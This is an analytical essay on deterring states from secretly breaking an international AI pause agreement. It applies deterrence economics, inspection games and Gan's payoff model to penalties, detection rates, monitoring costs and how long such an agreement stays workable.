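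One remedy Shavell considers for offenders who cannot pay is that a regulator might require a company to hold a minimum level of assets before doing something risky. The closest equivalent for states would be a deposit of reserves with a neutral custodian, which would hand a cheating state's deposit to the other signatories. This would make the penalty more certain, but it would not increase the most a state could lose. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, also notes that such requirements may keep out parties with few assets. An AI agreement with a very large deposit could likewise exclude poorer countries, or any government unwilling to leave that much of its wealth in foreign hands.

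Another remedy extends liability to people who can control the offender and have assets of their own. Under an AI agreement, these might include companies that supply chips to a secret project, or a country that hosts its data centre. The threat of liability might lead them to refuse to take part even if the cheater was undeterred. Shavell treats prison as a last resort, but no court could readily imprison the leader of a nuclear power.

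The remedy that carries over best is direct regulation of safety, which makes precautions a condition of the activity instead of relying on fear of later penalties. Plan A's chip counts and audited data centres work this way. They make a breakout harder to carry out, so their effect does not depend on how much the cheater has to lose. Shavell warns that regulation works only as well as the regulator can write suitable rules, and AI inspectors would have to keep up with a fast-moving technology.

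### The trouble with maximal penalties

Governments might respond to the ceiling by threatening their harshest penalty for any violation, however small, and a well-known economic argument supports this. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a government can get the same deterrence from a high fine with few inspections as from a low fine with many. Announcing a large fine costs less than paying inspectors, so in the simplest version of the theory the best fine is the largest one that offenders can pay.

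Stigler objects that offenders choose how serious a crime to commit as well as whether to commit one. If the law executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, the penalty gives someone who has already committed the assault no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Economists use the term marginal deterrence for discouraging an offender from committing a more serious crime, and it requires penalties that rise with the seriousness of the offence.

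An AI agreement would face the same problem. Suppose a state has hidden some undeclared chips as insurance but has not trained anything on them. Give this small breach a value of 2.7 if nobody notices, and a full breakout the usual 3.2. Inspectors have a 50 percent chance of finding either in time. Any violation, under a maximal rule, ends the agreement and brings the ruinous penalty of 1.8, so a state that is caught ends up with 1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8. The two options are then worth:

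- hidden chips left idle: (0.5 × −0.8) + (0.5 × 2.7) = 0.95
- full breakout: (0.5 × −0.8) + (0.5 × 3.2) = 1.2

A state that has always complied would choose neither, because compliance is worth 2.5. But a new government might discover that its predecessor had hidden the chips, or that an intelligence agency had done so without permission. The harshest rule would push that government towards a breakout, because confessing would bring ruin and leaving the chips idle would be worth less than using them.

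Now suppose that if the idle chips are discovered, the state loses only 0.3 and the agreement survives. Leaving the chips idle is then worth (0.5 × 2.2) + (0.5 × 2.7) = 2.45, far more than the 1.2 from a breakout but still slightly less than full compliance. With this milder penalty, a state with idle chips no longer does better by attempting a breakout.

Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, reach a similar conclusion in a formal model where offenders choose among several levels of a harmful activity. Expected penalties for the less harmful acts should rise more slowly than the harm they cause, and the law should permit some very minor acts. For AI, that would favour leniency towards paperwork errors or a handful of missing chips. But a small breach may also be the first stage of a breakout, so a mild penalty would have to come with closer inspection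 to stop the state from using the leniency to prepare.

Harsh penalties also do more harm when they are imposed by mistake. Stigler points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, since they suffer whether or not they obey the law. In an AI agreement, inspectors might mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret training site. With a penalty of 876, the chance of a complying state being wrongly punished would have to stay below about 0.17 percent, or the state would expect to do worse than in an open race and would have no reason to sign. With a penalty of 9.3, the limit would be about 14 percent.

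### Heavier penalties and better hiding places

The calculations so far assume that raising the penalty doesn't change the chance of detection. In practice, a larger penalty gives a cheater more reason to spend money on hiding. Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990) shows that when offenders can pay to reduce their chance of being caught, the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one.

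Sanchirico (2006) argues in *Detection Avoidance* that a longer sentence for securities fraud discourages some people from committing it but gives those who go ahead more reason to cover it up. After Enron's collapse exposed widespread corporate misconduct, Congress broadened the definition of obstruction of justice, and the US Sentencing Commission lengthened the sentences for it. Sanchirico argues that punishing the cover-up does not solve the problem, because it discourages some hiding but also gives offenders a reason to take more care to conceal any hiding they still do.

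A small drop in the chance of detection can cancel a large increase in the penalty. If a breakout is worth 100 and the chance of timely detection is 90 percent, a penalty of 9.3 is just enough to deter cheating. Suppose the signatories double it to about 19, and a cheater responds by building underground and splitting its chips between several sites. If this reduces the chance of timely detection to 80 percent, the required penalty rises to 22.9, and the doubled penalty is no longer enough unless hiding is very expensive.

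A penalty adds proportionally more to the motive for hiding when the prize is small. Lowering the chance of timely detection by one percentage point is worth a hundredth of everything the cheater would lose if caught. For a breakout worth 100, that is 0.99 without an added penalty and 1.08 with a penalty of 9.3. The cheater would hide very carefully in either case because it already has so much to lose. For a breakout worth 3.2, a penalty of 1.8 would nearly double the value of hiding, from 0.022 to 0.04 per point. Malik's problem is therefore most serious for modest prizes, where penalties are otherwise most useful.

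Offenders' efforts to hide do not always count against severe penalties. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, extends Malik's model and finds that the maximum fine is still efficient if those efforts respond more to how often the authorities punish than to how harshly. Nobody knows which response would be stronger in a state running a secret AI programme. Such a state would probably hide the programme even if there were no penalties, since discovery would end the agreement.

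Sanchirico recommends making concealment harder instead of punishing it more heavily. He favours investigations that exploit the limits of human memory and the fragility of conspiracies. A secret AI project would need its engineers, builders and power suppliers to all keep to the same false story, and interviewing them separately might expose the project without any change in the penalty.

### Punishing a winner, or a loser

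The timing of the 108 penalty in the second table is a bigger problem than its size. The penalty would fall on a state that had already won the prize, and a state that dominated the others could refuse to accept it. In Gan's model, no later move can penalise a breakout once it has succeeded.

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares the possible advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology and lost 292 people, while 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be as decisive, and thinks the winner could probably disable a rival's nuclear weapons before they were launched. Such a state would face no effective penalty if its cheating were discovered late, so cheating would be worthwhile whenever the breakout value exceeded 2.5.

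If Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, other states could go on punishing the cheater after it had won the race. But those weapons would also make winning worth less, so threats of later punishment are most believable when states have the least to gain from cheating.

Other states could still punish a cheater that tried for dominance and failed. In the illustrative case, 80 percent of the breakouts that nobody stops in time fall short of dominance and leave the cheater in an open race against rivals who now know what it did. If inspectors never caught anyone in time and the only penalty fell on these failures, it would have to be at least 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.9, to make the breakout a bad bet. That is very heavy, about half of the 1.8 that represents total ruin, but imposing it would not require anyone to coerce a dominant state.

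This threat is weakest against the leaders who most need deterring. The leader described earlier as confident at every stage puts the chance of dominance at 73 percent and values the breakout at 9.0. To deter that leader, a penalty on failures alone would have to be about 24, more than 13 times the ceiling, because the leader thinks failure is unlikely.

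## Does certain detection deter more than severe punishment?

If the signatories can't make a penalty heavy enough to deter such a leader, they could try to make detection more likely instead. Cesare Beccaria, an Italian jurist, made the classic case for this in 1764. He thought a moderate punishment that people were sure to suffer would restrain them better than a cruel one. Mungan and Klick, in *Identifying Criminals' Risk Preferences*, describe a 250-year-old presumption among people who study crime that certainty deters more than severity.

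Certain detection does not obviously deter more than severe punishment. If offenders simply multiply the penalty by the chance of receiving it, then doubling the chance should deter them as much as doubling the penalty.

### Becker's condition

Becker (1974) worked out in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, that offenders must enjoy risk for Beccaria to be right.

Suppose a thief faces a 25 percent chance of a fine of 40, so the expected fine is 10. The authorities could raise the expected fine to 20 by doubling either the chance or the fine. Doubling the fine creates the bigger gamble, because the thief would probably pay nothing but could lose 80. A cautious thief would find that worse than an even chance of losing 40, so the larger fine deters him more. Doubling the chance does more to deter a thief who likes to gamble.

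Becker's derivation makes this general. Let Y be the offender's income from the crime, f the punishment expressed in money, and p the chance of conviction. Let U be utility, the value the offender places on a sum of money. The expected utility of the crime is:

EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

If p rises by 1 percent, the offender is slightly more likely to lose the whole fine. This lowers expected utility by:

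0.01 × p × [U(Y) − U(Y − f)]

If f rises by 1 percent, the outcome after conviction becomes slightly worse. Writing U′(Y − f) for the value of one more unit of money to someone who has already paid the fine, the reduction is:

0.01 × p × f × U′(Y − f)

Dividing both by 0.01 × p × f shows that certainty deters more when:

**[U(Y) − U(Y − f)] / f > U′(Y − f)**

The left side is the average value to the offender of each unit of money the fine takes away. The right side is the value of one more unit after the offender has paid. The left side is larger only if each extra unit is worth more to the offender as the total grows, which economists call a preference for risk. The two sides are equal for someone indifferent to risk, and the right side is larger for someone who dislikes it, so severity deters that person more.

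Unlike Becker's offender, a state caught in time loses the prize, so a 1 percent rise in the probability of being caught in time, p, reduces the value of a breakout by 0.01 × p × (T − R + F). A 1 percent rise in the added penalty F reduces it by only 0.01 × p × F. Raising the probability therefore deters more than raising the penalty by the same percentage, even if the government is not risk-seeking.

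When breakout is worth 3.2 and the ruinous penalty is 1.8, raising the chance of timely detection by a given percentage deters 2.2 times as much as raising the penalty by the same percentage. When breakout is worth 100 and the penalty is 9.3, it deters nearly 12 times as much. If inspectors arrive too late to take the prize away, the two increases deter a risk-neutral state equally. For other states, the leader's attitude to risk determines which deters more, as in Becker's model.

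### Evidence from police and prisons

Research on crime mostly supports Beccaria, but the early evidence was unreliable. Studies in the 1960s and 1970s compared crime and punishment across American states, but they could not separate cause from effect because crime rates also influence sentencing. Nagin's chapter *Deterrence*, which draws on his 2013 review of the field, relies on a smaller number of better-designed studies. The table lists some of them.

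| What changed | How researchers isolated the effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adult courts, with harsher sentences, took over at age 18 in Florida | Compared offending just before and just after the birthday | A fall too small to distinguish from zero |
| A third serious offence in California brought 25 years or more in prison | Compared people with two qualifying convictions with people tried for a second but convicted of something lesser | Arrest rates about 20 percent lower |
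| Felons caught with guns in Richmond, Virginia, faced longer federal sentences | Compared adults with juveniles, and Richmond with similar cities | No apparent effect |
| Police presence on the Mall in Washington rose by perhaps 50 percent during terror alerts | Compared daily crime reports under high and ordinary alerts | A statistically significant fall in crime |
| Police roughly doubled patrols at places with a lot of crime | Assigned the extra patrols at random | Calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent |

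The Florida result comes from *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (Lee and McCrary, 2009), which estimates that the odds of offending fell by about 2 percent at age 18 and rules out a fall of 11 percent or more. From this, Lee and McCrary calculate that the elasticity of crime with respect to sentence length is no more than 0.13 in size, meaning that making sentences 10 percent longer would reduce offending by young people by at most 1.3 percent.

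More police seem to deter crime better than harsher sentences do. In *Criminal Deterrence*, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) reviewed about twenty years of economic research and found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, but far less evidence that it responds to the severity of sentences. Their earlier study of medium and large US cities from 1960 to 2010 estimated that 10 percent more police would reduce crime, weighted by its cost to society, by about 5 percent (an elasticity of roughly −0.5).

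The two elasticities aren't directly comparable. One concerns young people in Florida and the other whole cities, and hiring 10 percent more officers does not raise the chance of arrest by 10 percent. Extra police may also reduce crime by putting offenders in jail, which prevents further offences without deterring anybody. Estimates for severity vary too. The estimate from a mass suspension of prison sentences in Italy is much larger, at −0.74, but the grantmaker Coefficient Giving disputes how that result is interpreted and concludes from its own review that longer sentences deter little.

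Nagin refines Beccaria's principle in a way that matters for treaties. Punishment requires arrest, prosecution, conviction and sentencing, and the evidence that certainty deters is almost entirely about arrest. One study of young American men found that their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft rose by an average of 5.2 percentage points once they became legal adults, but it found no convincing change in their reported behavior.

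Nagin also thinks police deter crime mainly as "sentinels", whose presence discourages people from trying, rather than by catching them afterwards. When the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force in 1944, street robbery rose sharply, while fraud, which visible policing does less to prevent, was less affected. Sentinels provide deterrence by denial, and their closest equivalent in an AI agreement is an inspector stationed at a data centre, whose presence would make an illegal training run hard to start there. Investigators who search for hidden sites afterwards are more like detectives, and Nagin finds little evidence that better detective work deters crime.

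Certain detection still deters only if it leads to an unpleasant consequence. In a randomised trial that Nagin describes, people with unpaid court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced an imminent jail term, even a short one.

Offenders may also respond to penalties differently from other people, as Becker's result predicts. In *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions*, Block and Gerety (1995) ran laboratory experiments in which prisoners and university students faced monetary penalties. The prisoners responded much more to the certainty of a penalty than to its size, while the students responded more to its size. So the strong effect of certainty in crime statistics may partly reflect who becomes a criminal, and nobody has run such an experiment with heads of government.

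A review of perceptual deterrence research by the consultancy NSI (2024) reports that how people judge the risk of punishment often, but not always, affects how frequently they break rules. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, object that most researchers study certainty on its own, although every punishment also has some severity and some delay. A harsher sentence might deter very little when arrest is unlikely and much more when it is probable. They think it is still unclear under what conditions legal punishment deters.

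### What changes when the offender is a state

Most of the evidence against severity comes from lengthening prison sentences that were already long. Nagin believes that deterrence rises quickly with the first increments of punishment and then levels off. An AI agreement whose only sanction is its own collapse adds no further penalty, so it is at the start of that curve. The failure of California-style sentencing is therefore a poor argument against adding a moderate penalty.

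The success of policing also applies imperfectly to an AI agreement. Extra patrols count as a success if they prevent one burglary in ten, because a city can tolerate the other nine, but a single successful breakout could permanently end an agreement between two AI powers. Such an agreement also has only two potential offenders, and the average response of thousands of criminals is a poor guide to how one government will behave on one occasion.

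Criminals can learn their chances of being caught from experience. Stafford pointed out in earlier research that they learn from escaping punishment as well as from suffering it, and from what happens to people they know. A government considering a secret AI programme would have no such record, so its first small violation might become its main source of evidence. If it hid a few hundred chips for a year and no inspector asked about them, it could reasonably lower its estimate of the chance that a larger violation would be detected.

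Without a police force or court above the signatories, the steps after detection are also much less reliable than in an ordinary criminal case. Suppose inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding a breakout early, the injured government then has a 70 percent chance of accepting the evidence, and after that a 60 percent chance of responding in time. The timely detection probability is:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336

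That is barely above the illustrative threshold of 32 percent. Inspectors who were certain to detect cheating would raise it only to 42 percent. Keeping inspectors' chance of detection at 80 percent but making the government 90 percent likely to respond in time would raise it to 50 percent. A state could therefore increase certainty more by rehearsing its response, or agreeing beforehand on what counts as proof, than by hiring more inspectors.

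The government that judges the evidence is also the cheater's rival. It might exaggerate a minor breach to gain an advantage, or ignore a serious one to avoid a confrontation. It also decides how hard to look for violations, and that decision depends on what it thinks the other side will do.

### A game between cheater and inspector

In this simplified example, a state chooses whether to break out while its rival chooses whether to inspect, and neither can see the other's choice beforehand. An inspection always finds a breakout in time and lowers the rival's payoff by 0.1. The other payoffs are Gan's, with no added penalty. Each cell lists the state's payoff first and its rival's second.

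| | Rival inspects | Rival does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | 2.5, 2.4 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| State breaks out | 1.0, 0.9 | 3.2, 0.6 |

No fixed pair of choices by the state and its rival is stable. If the rival always inspects, the state complies. The rival then has no reason to keep paying for inspections, so it stops. Without inspections, the state does better by breaking out, which makes inspection worthwhile again.

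The only equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, is mixed, meaning that both sides act unpredictably. The rival must inspect just often enough to leave the state indifferent. That rate is the deterrence threshold, 32 percent. The state must break out just often enough to leave its rival indifferent. Call that probability y. If there is a breakout, inspecting saves the rival 0.4 before the cost of the inspection, the difference between racing (1.0) and waiting (0.6). The inspection costs 0.1 whatever the state does, so:

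0.4y = 0.1

y = 25 percent

Adding the ruinous penalty of 1.8 lowers the threshold, and with it the rival's inspection rate, to 17.5 percent. The state still breaks out 25 percent of the time, because the equation for y contains only the rival's payoffs, which haven't changed. But the rival now inspects about half as often, so the chance of an undetected breakout, which is 25 percent times the chance of no inspection, rises from 17 to 21 percent.

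Tsebelis drew attention to this result in 1989 in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*. Someone without an umbrella who is deciding whether to stay at home can treat the chance of rain as fixed, because the weather doesn't respond to the decision. A speeding driver who treats the chance of being caught as fixed commits what Tsebelis calls the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, because the police can patrol less when higher fines make drivers more careful.

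The result that higher penalties change what the police do but not the level of crime has been controversial because it seems to make penalties useless. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) found that it holds in some games but not others. Tsebelis (1993), in *Penalty and Crime*, replied with two more elaborate models, one in which both sides lack information and one in which they have more choices. Both models gave the original result.

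In the AI example, the answer changes if the penalty benefits the inspector. Suppose the cheater forfeits to its rival a deposit that each side values at 0.6. A successful inspection is then worth 1.0 to the rival instead of 0.4, so the state can break out only 10 percent of the time before its rival prefers to inspect constantly. The inspection rate falls from 32 to 25 percent, but the chance of an uncaught breakout still drops from 17 to 7.5 percent. Such a deposit would need an independent judge, because the rival would also profit from a false accusation.

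Reducing the cost of inspection from 0.1 to 0.04 would have a similar effect in this game, lowering the equilibrium chance of a breakout to 10 percent without any penalty. Cheating would fall even though the inspection rate would stay at 32 percent, because the rival would need less suspicion to justify inspecting.

### Announcing the inspection rate

In the game, the rival can quietly cut back on inspections. *Inspection Games* (2002), a survey by Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, examines what happens if the inspector first commits to an inspection rate and announces it. The other side then chooses how to behave, knowing the rate but not when an inspection will come.

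Suppose the rival announces a binding commitment to inspect 33 percent of the time. Breaking out is then worth 2.47 to the state, slightly less than the 2.5 from complying, so a state that wants the highest payoff complies. The rival's expected payoff also rises, from about 2.0 without an announcement to almost 2.5. It still has to carry out some inspections, but it no longer suffers breakouts.

Penalties also become useful again. With an added penalty of 1.8, the rival could save on inspections by announcing an inspection rate of 18 percent and still deter a breakout.

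An announced inspection rate is hard to maintain. If it deters cheating, every inspection finds a compliant state, and a finance ministry will ask why it is paying for them. A state that expected the ministry to cut funding would no longer believe the announced rate. A treaty could help by fixing the number of visits, funding the inspectorate several years ahead and choosing sites by a lottery that both sides can watch. Permanent monitoring equipment would help more, since nobody would have to decide each month whether to send a team.

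The inspection rate needed for deterrence also depends on how much the leader values a breakout. Deterring a leader who privately values it at 10 takes a chance of detection above 83 percent, so if an inspection would find only half of all breakouts, no inspection rate is high enough.

### Why states don't simply buy more certainty

Inspections can make a state less secure, and the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this helps to explain why arms control is so rare. A state must reveal enough to prove that it is complying, but the same access can show a rival where the state is vulnerable and how to attack it in a later war. If proving compliance requires more openness than the state can safely allow, no agreement is possible, even if both sides would prefer mutual restraint to an arms race.

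In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies their argument to AI and illustrates the problem with the nuclear test ban negotiations of 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have required visits to the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. The visits would have provided reassurance but also chances to spy.

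Daley points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was prepared to accept, rather than a technical calculation. The difference could still matter. Suppose inspectors chose at random from 50 unexplained tremors a year. If one was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6 percent chance of finding it and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If ten were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be 50 percent with three inspections and 81 percent with seven. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but a country that needed only one test would still have had a good chance of escaping detection.

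The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never settled on a number. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which required intrusive inspections. An AI agreement could end the same way, limiting large data centres, which are visible from outside, but not the research that makes each chip more productive.

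The problem may be harder with AI. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so closely connected. An inspector can count missile launchers without learning much about a country's banks or hospitals, but finding out what a large AI cluster is doing might require access to commercial secrets and military projects on the same chips.

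Inspections expose the secrets of honest and dishonest states alike, so that exposure does not in itself make cheating more attractive than compliance, but it does make the agreement less attractive relative to an open race. In Gan's numbers, mutual compliance is worth 1.5 more to a state than an open race. If raising the chance of timely detection from 32 to 90 percent exposed secrets worth 1.6 to a state, it would rather race, even though the inspections would deter its rival very effectively.

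Better technology could reduce the exposure. Daley describes chips that use cryptography to prove how their owners have used them without revealing the details of the training run. A joint secretariat could receive only those records, compare them with chip inventories and request a site visit when the two did not match. These methods still leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement could use to demand more access. Better AI might not settle the argument, because software that is better at detecting violations in monitoring data would also be better at extracting secrets from it.

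Daley thinks such monitoring is most plausible when neither side can be sure that a temporary lead will last, because both then gain from warning of the other's progress. If a large enough lead would bring lasting dominance, a country that expected to fall behind might still welcome inspectors, but one that expected to win would have little reason to let them in.

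## Is a return to open racing enough of a penalty?

Even good inspections deter cheating only if getting caught has consequences. The simplest consequence is a return to open racing, which the injured state can begin without a court ruling or a coalition's agreement on sanctions. It will usually want to, because racing is better for it than standing still while its rival advances. Reversion is therefore the default penalty in an AI agreement, since it remains even if every other threat turns out to be a bluff.

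Whether the penalty is large enough depends on how much worse an open race is than the agreement. Gan builds the payoffs for both from a few simple parts.

### What the payoffs consist of

| Part | Symbol | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| Value of surviving, apart from any strategic control | Y | 1 |
| Value of complete strategic control | Z | 4 |
| Share of control a state expects if both comply or both race | s | 1/2 |
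| Risk of catastrophe if neither state advances, one does, or both do | k₀, k₁, k₂ | 10%, 20%, 40% |
| Cost of developing AI | c | 0.8 |
| Cost of pausing | b | 0.2 |

A catastrophe wipes out both survival and control, but the state has still paid its costs. The four payoffs are then:

- compliance: C = (1 − k₀)(Y + sZ) − b = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5
- breakout: T = (1 − k₁)(Y + Z) − c = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2
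- open race: R = (1 − k₂)(Y + sZ) − c = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0
- waiting: S = (1 − k₁)Y − b = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

A state expects half of the control whether both sides comply or both race. Complying is worth 1.5 more than racing only because it lowers the risk of catastrophe, which is worth 0.9, and saves on development, which is worth 0.6. So in this model, a return to open racing penalizes a cheater only through greater danger and expense. A leader who thought an open race was no more dangerous than a pause would expect to lose only the 0.6 in development costs.

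### Would the injured state really restart?

Restarting is better for the injured state than waiting when R is greater than S, which, after some rearranging, means:

**(1 − k₂)sZ > (c − b) + (k₂ − k₁)Y**

The left side is the control that the state regains by racing, multiplied by its chance of surviving the race. With the illustrative values, that is 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The right side is the added cost of racing plus the added danger to the state's survival, which is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. The left side is larger by 0.4, so the state does better by restarting the race, and its threat to do so is credible.

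The margin is fairly narrow. If racing were much more dangerous, the injured state might prefer to wait, as it does at first in a high-risk version of Gan's model.

### How much monitoring both sides will pay for

Gan's game has two players, a leader whose AI is ahead and a follower. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and if the follower refuses, they race. If the follower accepts, both countries pay for the monitoring up front, and each then decides whether to pause or to advance in secret.

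If one of them cheats, evidence may come to light at any moment, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that nothing turns up within a response window of w months is e^(−mw), so the timely detection probability p is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating does not pay as long as:

e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R

Taking logarithms gives the lowest rate of findings that deters:

**m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w**

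The logarithm is 0.383. With a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.383 / 12, or about 0.032 findings a month. This is the 32 percent threshold expressed as a rate.

The monitoring rate m also has an upper limit, because neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. Gan sets the cost to each at 27m, so m cannot exceed 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. At the start of the pause, the rate needed to deter cheating is comfortably below that. It costs each country 0.86, which leaves the agreement worth 1.64, still better than racing. But Gan's result shows only that cooperation is possible, since both countries will race if each expects the other to.

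The 68 percent chance that an attempted breakout succeeds is much harder to reduce. Cutting it to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it. The most monitoring they would both pay for gives a 49 percent chance of timely detection. In this example, the two countries would pay for enough monitoring to make cheating a bad bet, but not enough to make an attempt likely to fail.

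### The agreement clock

Even that bargain gets worse with time, because the pause stops AI research but not the construction of data centres. Gan assumes that the world's computing power doubles every six months, which means it quadruples in a year. Quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so a secret programme that starts a year later can work about twice as fast.

The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because about 81 percent of its progress at first comes from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. It then has to rely on its own research, which the extra chips speed up. The table shows what happens if both countries comply at first and the follower breaks out later.

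| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for inspections, even though enough inspection would still deter cheating. The agreement stops being worth its cost when the window falls below 6.9 months. This happens 18.9 months into the pause, whereas Plan A's pause is supposed to last five years. The visible gap between the two countries' AI does not change during those 18.9 months.

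The date is sensitive to Gan's assumptions, especially about the cost of monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would hold until month 31.8, which is too late in the example's three-year pause for a cheater to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. If it cost twice as much, there would be no agreement to begin with. If compute doubled every three months, cooperation would end in month 10.9.

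The agreement also fails sooner if the injured country reacts slowly. If that country needs one month to restart its programme, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8, and if it needs two, to month 10.9. Each month of preparation that a government skips therefore shortens the agreement by about four months.

Gan also considers a promise by both countries to do the same amount of safety research during the pause, verified by inspectors. This lowers the risk of catastrophe under the agreement and raises C from 2.5 to about 2.6, which is enough to extend cooperation to month 25.5. By the same arithmetic, either adding the ruinous penalty of 1.8 or halving the cost of monitoring would cut the shortest workable window to about 3.5 months.

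The weakest part of the clock is that Gan counts a breakout as successful once the follower passes the frozen leader. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits out the whole three years, the leader still reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field in month 39.6, before the follower does. The follower's breakout is worth 3.2 only if it can do something decisive while it is temporarily ahead. Anyone persuaded by the doubts about short leads will think the clock underestimates how long a successful breakout takes.

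### When the rivals are nearly equal

On the other hand, the lead may be less than six months, judging by the gap between public models, and Gan finds that agreements between closely matched rivals are harder to sustain.

If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and does not need to borrow the leader's ideas, it can catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12. Deterring it therefore takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's normal cost, the two countries would never sign. At half that cost, they could sign, because the agreement would need a window of only about 3.5 months. An intermediate follower, which gets 41 percent of its initial progress from the leader, catches up in 7.6 months. An agreement with it lasts only until month 2.5.

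If the two countries are also equal in capability, whichever one cheats takes the lead immediately. If a slight lead were enough to win, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead the cheater would need to win, measured in months of progress at full speed.

| Lead that would be decisive | Last month in which cooperation is workable |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never |
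| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

So how long an agreement between equals lasts depends on how hard it is to turn a lead into dominance. Hidden submarines and hardened data centres would give inspectors more time as well as protect against an attack.

In an unequal race, the follower most needs deterring, because it expects to come off worse, gains less from the agreement and has more reason to gamble. If the leader could expect 55 percent of strategic control instead of half, cooperation would end in month 10.8. If the leader could expect 60 percent, it would end in month 2.9.

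### A prize without limit

The earlier calculations with a breakout worth 100 kept the values of compliance and open racing fixed, and the deterrence threshold climbed towards 100 percent. In Gan's formulas, by contrast, a state that complies keeps its share of the prize, and C and R rise along with T if strategic control becomes more valuable.

Gan does not work out where this leads, but it takes only a few lines. Keeping every other value in the example and letting Z vary gives:

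T − C = 0.35Z − 0.7

T − R = 0.5Z + 0.2

**p\* = (0.35Z − 0.7) / (0.5Z + 0.2)**

As Z grows, the fixed numbers matter less and less, and the threshold approaches 0.35 / 0.5, or 70 percent.

| Value of complete control (Z) | Compliance (C) | Breakout (T) | Open race (R) | Deterrence threshold (p\*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 32% |
| 10 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 54% |
| 20 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 5.8 | 62% |
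| 100 | 45.7 | 80.0 | 29.8 | 68% |
| No limit | – | – | – | 70% |

Deterring a breakout worth 100 now requires a 69 percent chance of timely detection instead of 98.5 percent. A return to open racing could by itself deter a state that values control almost without limit, provided inspectors and governments could respond in time to seven breakouts in ten. A larger prize also gives both countries more reason to pay for monitoring. When control is worth 100, each gains 15.9 from the agreement, and at Gan's price they could afford enough findings for a window of about two months to suffice.

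The result depends most on the assumption that complying preserves half of the prize. This is plausible for a pause like Plan A's, after which both countries would resume development and might end up with comparable power, but much less so for a permanent ban on superintelligence, under which nobody would get the prize. The result also assumes that C and R grow in proportion to Z, so that half of the control is worth half as much as all of it. A leader who wants to be safe from foreign domination may see it that way, but one who wants to rule the world would place little value on ruling half of it, which moves the threshold back towards 100 percent.

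The 70 percent figure also assumes that the catastrophe risks stay at 10, 20 and 40 percent, although a more valuable prize might make both sides race more recklessly. Finally, it assumes equal shares. If a state expects only a quarter of the control both under the agreement and in an open race, but all of it from a breakout, its threshold tends to 88 percent. If it expects only a tenth, the threshold tends to 96 percent. Weaker countries with a real chance of breaking out would therefore need either a larger share of the benefits or much closer monitoring than the 70 percent figure implies.

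### Where reversion falls short

In Gan's game, a return to open racing hurts the honest state as much as the cheater, lowering each one's payoff from 2.5 to 1.0. The honest state can only restart or wait in the game, but real governments could also negotiate. If the cheater offered to close its hidden site and return to compliance, both countries would prefer that to a race. A state that expects such an offer to be accepted has less reason to fear being caught cheating.

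Let g be the chance that the injured state takes the cheater back on the old terms. The threshold becomes:

**p\* = (T − C) / [T − R − g(C − R)]**

With an even chance of forgiveness, it rises from 32 to 48 percent, and with an 80 percent chance, to 70 percent. A treaty could limit the damage by setting harsh conditions for readmission, such as surrendering chips or accepting closer inspection, so that a cheater would do better by returning than by racing but clearly worse than if it had never cheated.

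A state that expects the agreement to fail anyway has little to lose by breaking it. Suppose its leaders give the agreement a 50 percent chance of surviving even if they comply. Compliance is then worth 1.75, halfway between 2.5 and 1.0, and the threshold doubles to 66 percent. A government that foresees monitoring becoming unaffordable in month 19 also has less to lose by cheating in month 12. Repeated dealings between patient states might make cheating less attractive, but Gan's game has only one round.

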